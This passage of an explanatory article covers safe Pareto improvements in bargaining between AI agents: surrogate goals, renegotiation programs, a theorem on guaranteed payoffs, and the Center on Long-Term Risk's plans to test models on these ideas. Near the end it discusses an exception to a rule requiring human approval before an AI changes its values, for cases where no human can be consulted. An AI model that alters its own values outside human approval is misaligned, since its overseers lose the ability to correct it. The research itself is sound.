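Suppose an extortionist demands 30 from a company and threatens to break into its servers and destroy records worth 100 to it. Carrying out the threat would cost him 5. The company's negotiating agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time.

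1. The company builds a new agent that also dislikes the deletion of a certain worthless file.
2. It adjusts this dislike so that the new agent gives in to threats against the file 60% of the time, just as it does to threats against the records.
3. Deleting the file would cost the extortionist 4.9, slightly less than destroying the records. He makes 16.04 on average by threatening the file and 16 by threatening the records, so he threatens the file.
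4. If the agent refuses and he carries out the threat, the company loses nothing it values. Its average loss falls from 58 to 18.

The extortionist has almost no reason to change his demand, because the new agent is just as likely to give in as the old one. DiGiovanni calls such a policy *concession-equivalent*. An agent can adopt one without changing its goals more broadly, since it only has to respond to threats in this way.

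The arrangement fails if the new agent resists threats more often because the records are safe. If it gave in to threats against the file less than about 59.9% of the time, the extortionist would make more by threatening the records. He may also doubt that the agent will behave as the company says. The company can compensate him for this risk by having the agent give in just as readily to threats that cost him noticeably less to carry out.

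### When agents respond to the lower cost

Both methods require the agents to behave as though a clash were as bad as before. Suppose the drivers know that a crash now gives each of them only −1 and take this into account. If the other driver swerves, daring gives 0 and swerving gives −0.5. If the other driver dares, both choices give −1. Daring is never worse and sometimes better, so both drivers dare and get −1 each. If both had swerved, each would have got −0.5.

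The effect on their payoffs depends on how often they would have crashed without the change. The table compares drivers who dare independently once in 19 games, as in the earlier equilibrium, with the overconfident drivers, who both dare every time.

| Arrangement | Average payoff if each would dare once in 19 games | Payoff if both would always dare |
|---|---|---|
| A crash costs 10 | about −0.53 | −10 |
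| A crash costs 1, and the drivers behave as before | about −0.50 | −1 |
| A crash costs 1, and both drivers always dare | −1 | −1 |

Every outcome except the crash is worth −0.5 per driver on average. Replacing the crash with a milder outcome that leads everyone to dare is therefore an improvement only if more than one game in 19 would otherwise have ended in a crash. Making the milder outcome slightly worse than giving in does not help much. If it is worth −1.1, a driver should still dare unless it thinks the other driver is more than 83% likely to dare.

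Economists call this problem moral hazard. Insurance can have the same effect, since people who no longer bear the full cost of an accident may take less care to avoid it. A driver will therefore want evidence that its opponent will keep bargaining as though a crash cost 10. DiGiovanni distinguishes two versions of this requirement:

- *Participation independence*: the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part in the arrangement.
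- *Foreknowledge independence*: the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse.

An agent might demand 60% of a resource from everyone because it expects most of them to take part, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had expected them to refuse. This demand satisfies the first condition, because it does not depend on what the counterpart decides, but it fails the second. If the agent then meets one that is not taking part, the higher demand makes a real fight more likely. DiGiovanni argues clearly for the first condition but is less sure that the second is necessary.

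Both conditions are hard to verify, for the same reason that Clippy could not easily check Friendly's promise. Reading an agent's program may show that it makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part, but not whether its designers chose a higher demand because they expected crashes to do little harm.

Surrogate goals might make verification easier. If an agent hands all its future bargaining to a successor that actually dislikes the surrogate outcome, others need only verify the successor's goals. The successor has no reason to take extra risks, because it still regards a clash as very bad. But this works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before it settles its demands. Otherwise, it can set its demands knowing that others will later threaten only the surrogate, so a clash would not hurt it.

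### Renegotiation programs

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement leaves the agents' goals alone and adds a second stage to their bargaining programs. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program, which sets its demands, and a proposal for what to do if those demands clash. In Chicken it works like this:

1. A's program checks whether B's is also a renegotiation program. If not, A's ordinary program decides what to do.
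2. If it is, A's program works out what the two ordinary programs would do against each other.
3. If they would not crash, each driver does what its ordinary program prescribes.
4. If they would crash, the programs compare their proposals. If both propose the same replacement, they carry it out. Otherwise they crash.

If both agents add this second stage to their ordinary programs and make the same proposal, neither can end up worse off than before. This is true of every pair of ordinary programs, so the change is a safe Pareto improvement.

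The replacement can still be a conflict. DiGiovanni imagines two agents bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands a half share whatever happens. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but if the demands clash, both agents try to seize control without using any doomsday devices, which makes the conflict much less destructive.

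The proposals may not match. If A proposes a replacement that favours A, and B proposes one that favours B, they crash anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *selection problem*, and it could bring back the original disagreement in a new form.

### A guarantee for agents with different priors

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offered a partial solution in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. They consider players who know each other's payoffs and simultaneously submit programs that can read each other's code. Each player has its own beliefs about what the other will submit and chooses the program it expects to do best. The players' beliefs may be wrong and may conflict, so the model covers the two drivers who each expect the other to swerve.

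The paper's main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to use a program that guarantees every player at least the payoff of their own least preferred efficient outcome, provided the others do the same. The paper calls these guaranteed payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*. In Chicken, they are −1 for each driver.

An online summary of the paper, *Update for readers*, gives another example. Two countries are dividing a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 50. Each country's least preferred efficient outcome is for the other to take everything, which is worth 0 to it. With the guarantee, neither country gets less than 0, even if both insist on the whole territory. For example, they might both stay out of the territory.

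To deal with the selection problem, each program announces a set of acceptable replacements instead of a single one. If the drivers in Chicken would otherwise crash, each accepts any outcome that gives the other exactly −1 and itself between −1 and 0. The only outcome in both sets is −1 each, so they reach it without bargaining. If the sets have more than one outcome in common, a rule chosen in advance picks one that is efficient among them.

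A avoids offering B more than −1 because a better offer would encourage daring. If A also accepted −0.5 each, a driver that would have swerved when A dared, and so received −1, could get −0.5 by daring too. With a replacement worth −1, that driver gains nothing by daring instead of swerving.

A's offer also has to depend on B's program. Suppose that after a clash B would have accepted an outcome worth −0.3 to A and −1.2 to B. If A's set always included −1 each, the rule might pick that outcome instead, leaving A 0.7 worse off. So A first works out what would have happened without the extra offer, then adds only outcomes that are at least as good for itself as that result.

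Now consider whether A should add the offer to its program. For any program that B might have submitted, there are three possibilities:

- The drivers would not have crashed, and A does at least as well as before.
- They would have crashed, and B's program does not accept anything in A's offer. They still crash.
- They would have crashed, and B's program accepts. A gets at least −1 instead of −10.

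The offer never makes A worse off, whichever program B has chosen, so it is worth making whatever probabilities A gives to those programs. B can reach the same conclusion from a completely different prior, so the result doesn't require a shared prior about demands. Each of the two overconfident drivers can remain 97% sure that the other will swerve. Each expects to gain 0.27 from making the offer, and when they meet, each loses 1 instead of 10.

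A driver that is certain the other will yield expects to gain nothing from making the offer. The theorem assumes that an indifferent player still makes it, on the grounds that agents generally prefer more chances to coordinate.

The paper also shows that players aren't guaranteed anything better than the Pareto meet minimum. If A thinks B is likely enough to accept A's favourite outcome after a clash, A may not want to offer B anything above −1. The guarantee prevents the worst conflicts, but it helps little when giving in completely is almost as bad as fighting. For example, if swerving while the other dares gave −9 instead of −1, the drivers would be sure of avoiding only one unit of damage.

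### What the agents have to believe about each other

The three-part comparison above assumes that B's program does not treat A worse because of the offer. The theorem therefore requires each player to be certain that an opponent that does not renegotiate will treat the player's renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated the ordinary program inside it. Each player must also be certain that an opponent that does renegotiate will not respond to the player's extra offers by withdrawing outcomes the player would have preferred.

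The argument for these assumptions is that B would gain nothing by punishing A. A's offer leaves B no better off than giving in would, so B has no reason to hold out for it.

But B may also have nothing to lose by holding out. Suppose A intends to dare and is 97% sure that B will swerve. A's expected payoff without the offer is −0.3. A is better off not making the offer if it would lead more than about 28% of would-be swervers to dare instead. For a driver that is 99% sure, the threshold is about 9%. So agents that disagree about each other's demands can still accept the arrangement, but only if both believe that offering it won't make opponents much more aggressive.

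*Update for readers* originally described the assumptions about players' beliefs as "mild". On 4 July 2026 the authors added a note saying that they had relaxed some strong statements about how plausible the assumptions were. They now call the assumptions "arguably strong". The theorem has not changed, but the authors claim less about whether real agents would meet its conditions.

Lukas Finnveden objected that, in the published version, A offers its fallback to any opponent with the right kind of program, even one that has become more demanding because of the offer. B could therefore accept fewer of the outcomes that favour A and still rely on the fallback. The proposed repair is for A to make its offer only if B doesn't do this, so that B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thought this repair promising but was not very confident that it worked.

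*Update for readers* also says that each agent must either regard its own commitment as negligible evidence about what others will commit to, or leave such evidence out of its decision. This condition matters especially for updateless agents. The theorem compares A's options against each of B's possible programs in turn, holding the probabilities of those programs fixed. An agent that expects others to reason as it does cannot hold them fixed. It might think that if it dares more often because a crash would do less damage, its opponent will probably do so too. Or it might see its own willingness to renegotiate as a sign that its opponent will be willing, which would make the offer more attractive. The theorem does not cover either case.

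It also assumes that the players commit simultaneously. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting the core argument does not depend on this, but he wants to check it more carefully.

### Agents that ignore each other

A renegotiation program has to check what kind of program it is facing. An agent that ignores all information about its opponents can't do this, so it neither makes nor accepts an offer. If it dares and its opponent does too, they crash and lose the full 10.

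Such an agent may refuse to look, for the same reason Bob hesitated to read Alice's program. An opponent that knows the agent will accept a less damaging crash might dare more often.

DiGiovanni acknowledges a milder version of this objection, which he credits to James Faville and Finnveden. Agents that fear exploitation might ignore the details of each other's programs and respond only to rough signs, such as whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent that doesn't use them might then bargain harder against every agent that does. A's promise to withdraw its offer from aggressive opponents won't deter such an agent, because it never reads the promise.

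DiGiovanni's June 2026 bargaining model suggests a partial answer. In his example, Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expected this to influence her. Alice removes that incentive by refusing to learn what he has done until she has committed. She can then accept information from him again and let her program respond to his. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob might try the same thing.

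He also suggests that AI systems could separate their basic commitments from a renegotiation layer built around them. An agent could then choose its demand without observing the other agent, and the renegotiation layer would need to check only whether the demands conflict and whether the other agent has a compatible layer. The agent would keep most of its protection against being influenced and still avoid the worst outcome.

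But it would not persuade every agent. A driver that is 99.9% sure the other will swerve expects to lose only 0.01 from the risk of a crash. It would refuse the extra layer if it thought the layer would lead even 1% of the opponents that would otherwise yield to dare instead. If the driver is updateless, later evidence about its opponents may not change its decision. DiGiovanni's agenda lists the objection about rough signs as a question for further research.

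### Testing current AI systems

DiGiovanni wrote the April 2026 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches worst-case risks from advanced AI. He expects that capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help. But he worries that early systems, or the people supervising them, might rule them out by mistake. For example, a system could hastily commit to fight over any demand above a certain level, with no exception for a renegotiated outcome.

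A rule meant for safety could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, developers might forbid the system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems might then kill everyone who could give that approval. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot possibly consult a human.

The agenda includes tests for several kinds of failure in current models:

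- A model makes or recommends a commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for one.
- It fails to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable.
- It misunderstands the idea even after reading an explanation, or makes plain mistakes about the other side's incentives.
- It treats a disputed question in the theory as settled.
- It commits itself in a high-stakes decision without looking into such options, although it has the time and the tools to do so.

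The tests would start with conversations, then move to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents, and later to more elaborate simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers also want to see whether models do better when given good material on the subject. They focus on clear errors because broader attempts to change how models bargain could have harmful side effects.

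DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he is unsure how much the behaviour of current models reveals about later ones. The tests also provide incomplete evidence about models' priors. A model might explain renegotiation correctly but still refuse to renegotiate because it is so confident that others will yield.

The agenda's other two strands are theoretical work on when agents would agree to these arrangements and preparing for AI systems to do some of that work. In April, the researchers' informal impression was that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of context, though they helped with some tasks.

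The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out these arrangements. The group was also building a benchmark for how well models understand and reason about them. The update does not report how often the models failed. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a workflow for further tests and a rough account of which errors should count as unambiguous.

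Progress is slow partly because so few people work on the subject. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the safe Pareto improvements (SPI) fundamentals* put the total at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers, and the group ran a four-week online course in August 2026 to train more. A newer post listed on its *Research* page discusses three obstacles that might keep an agent out of a renegotiation agreement, and when each can be overcome: the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and the problem of selecting the same replacement.
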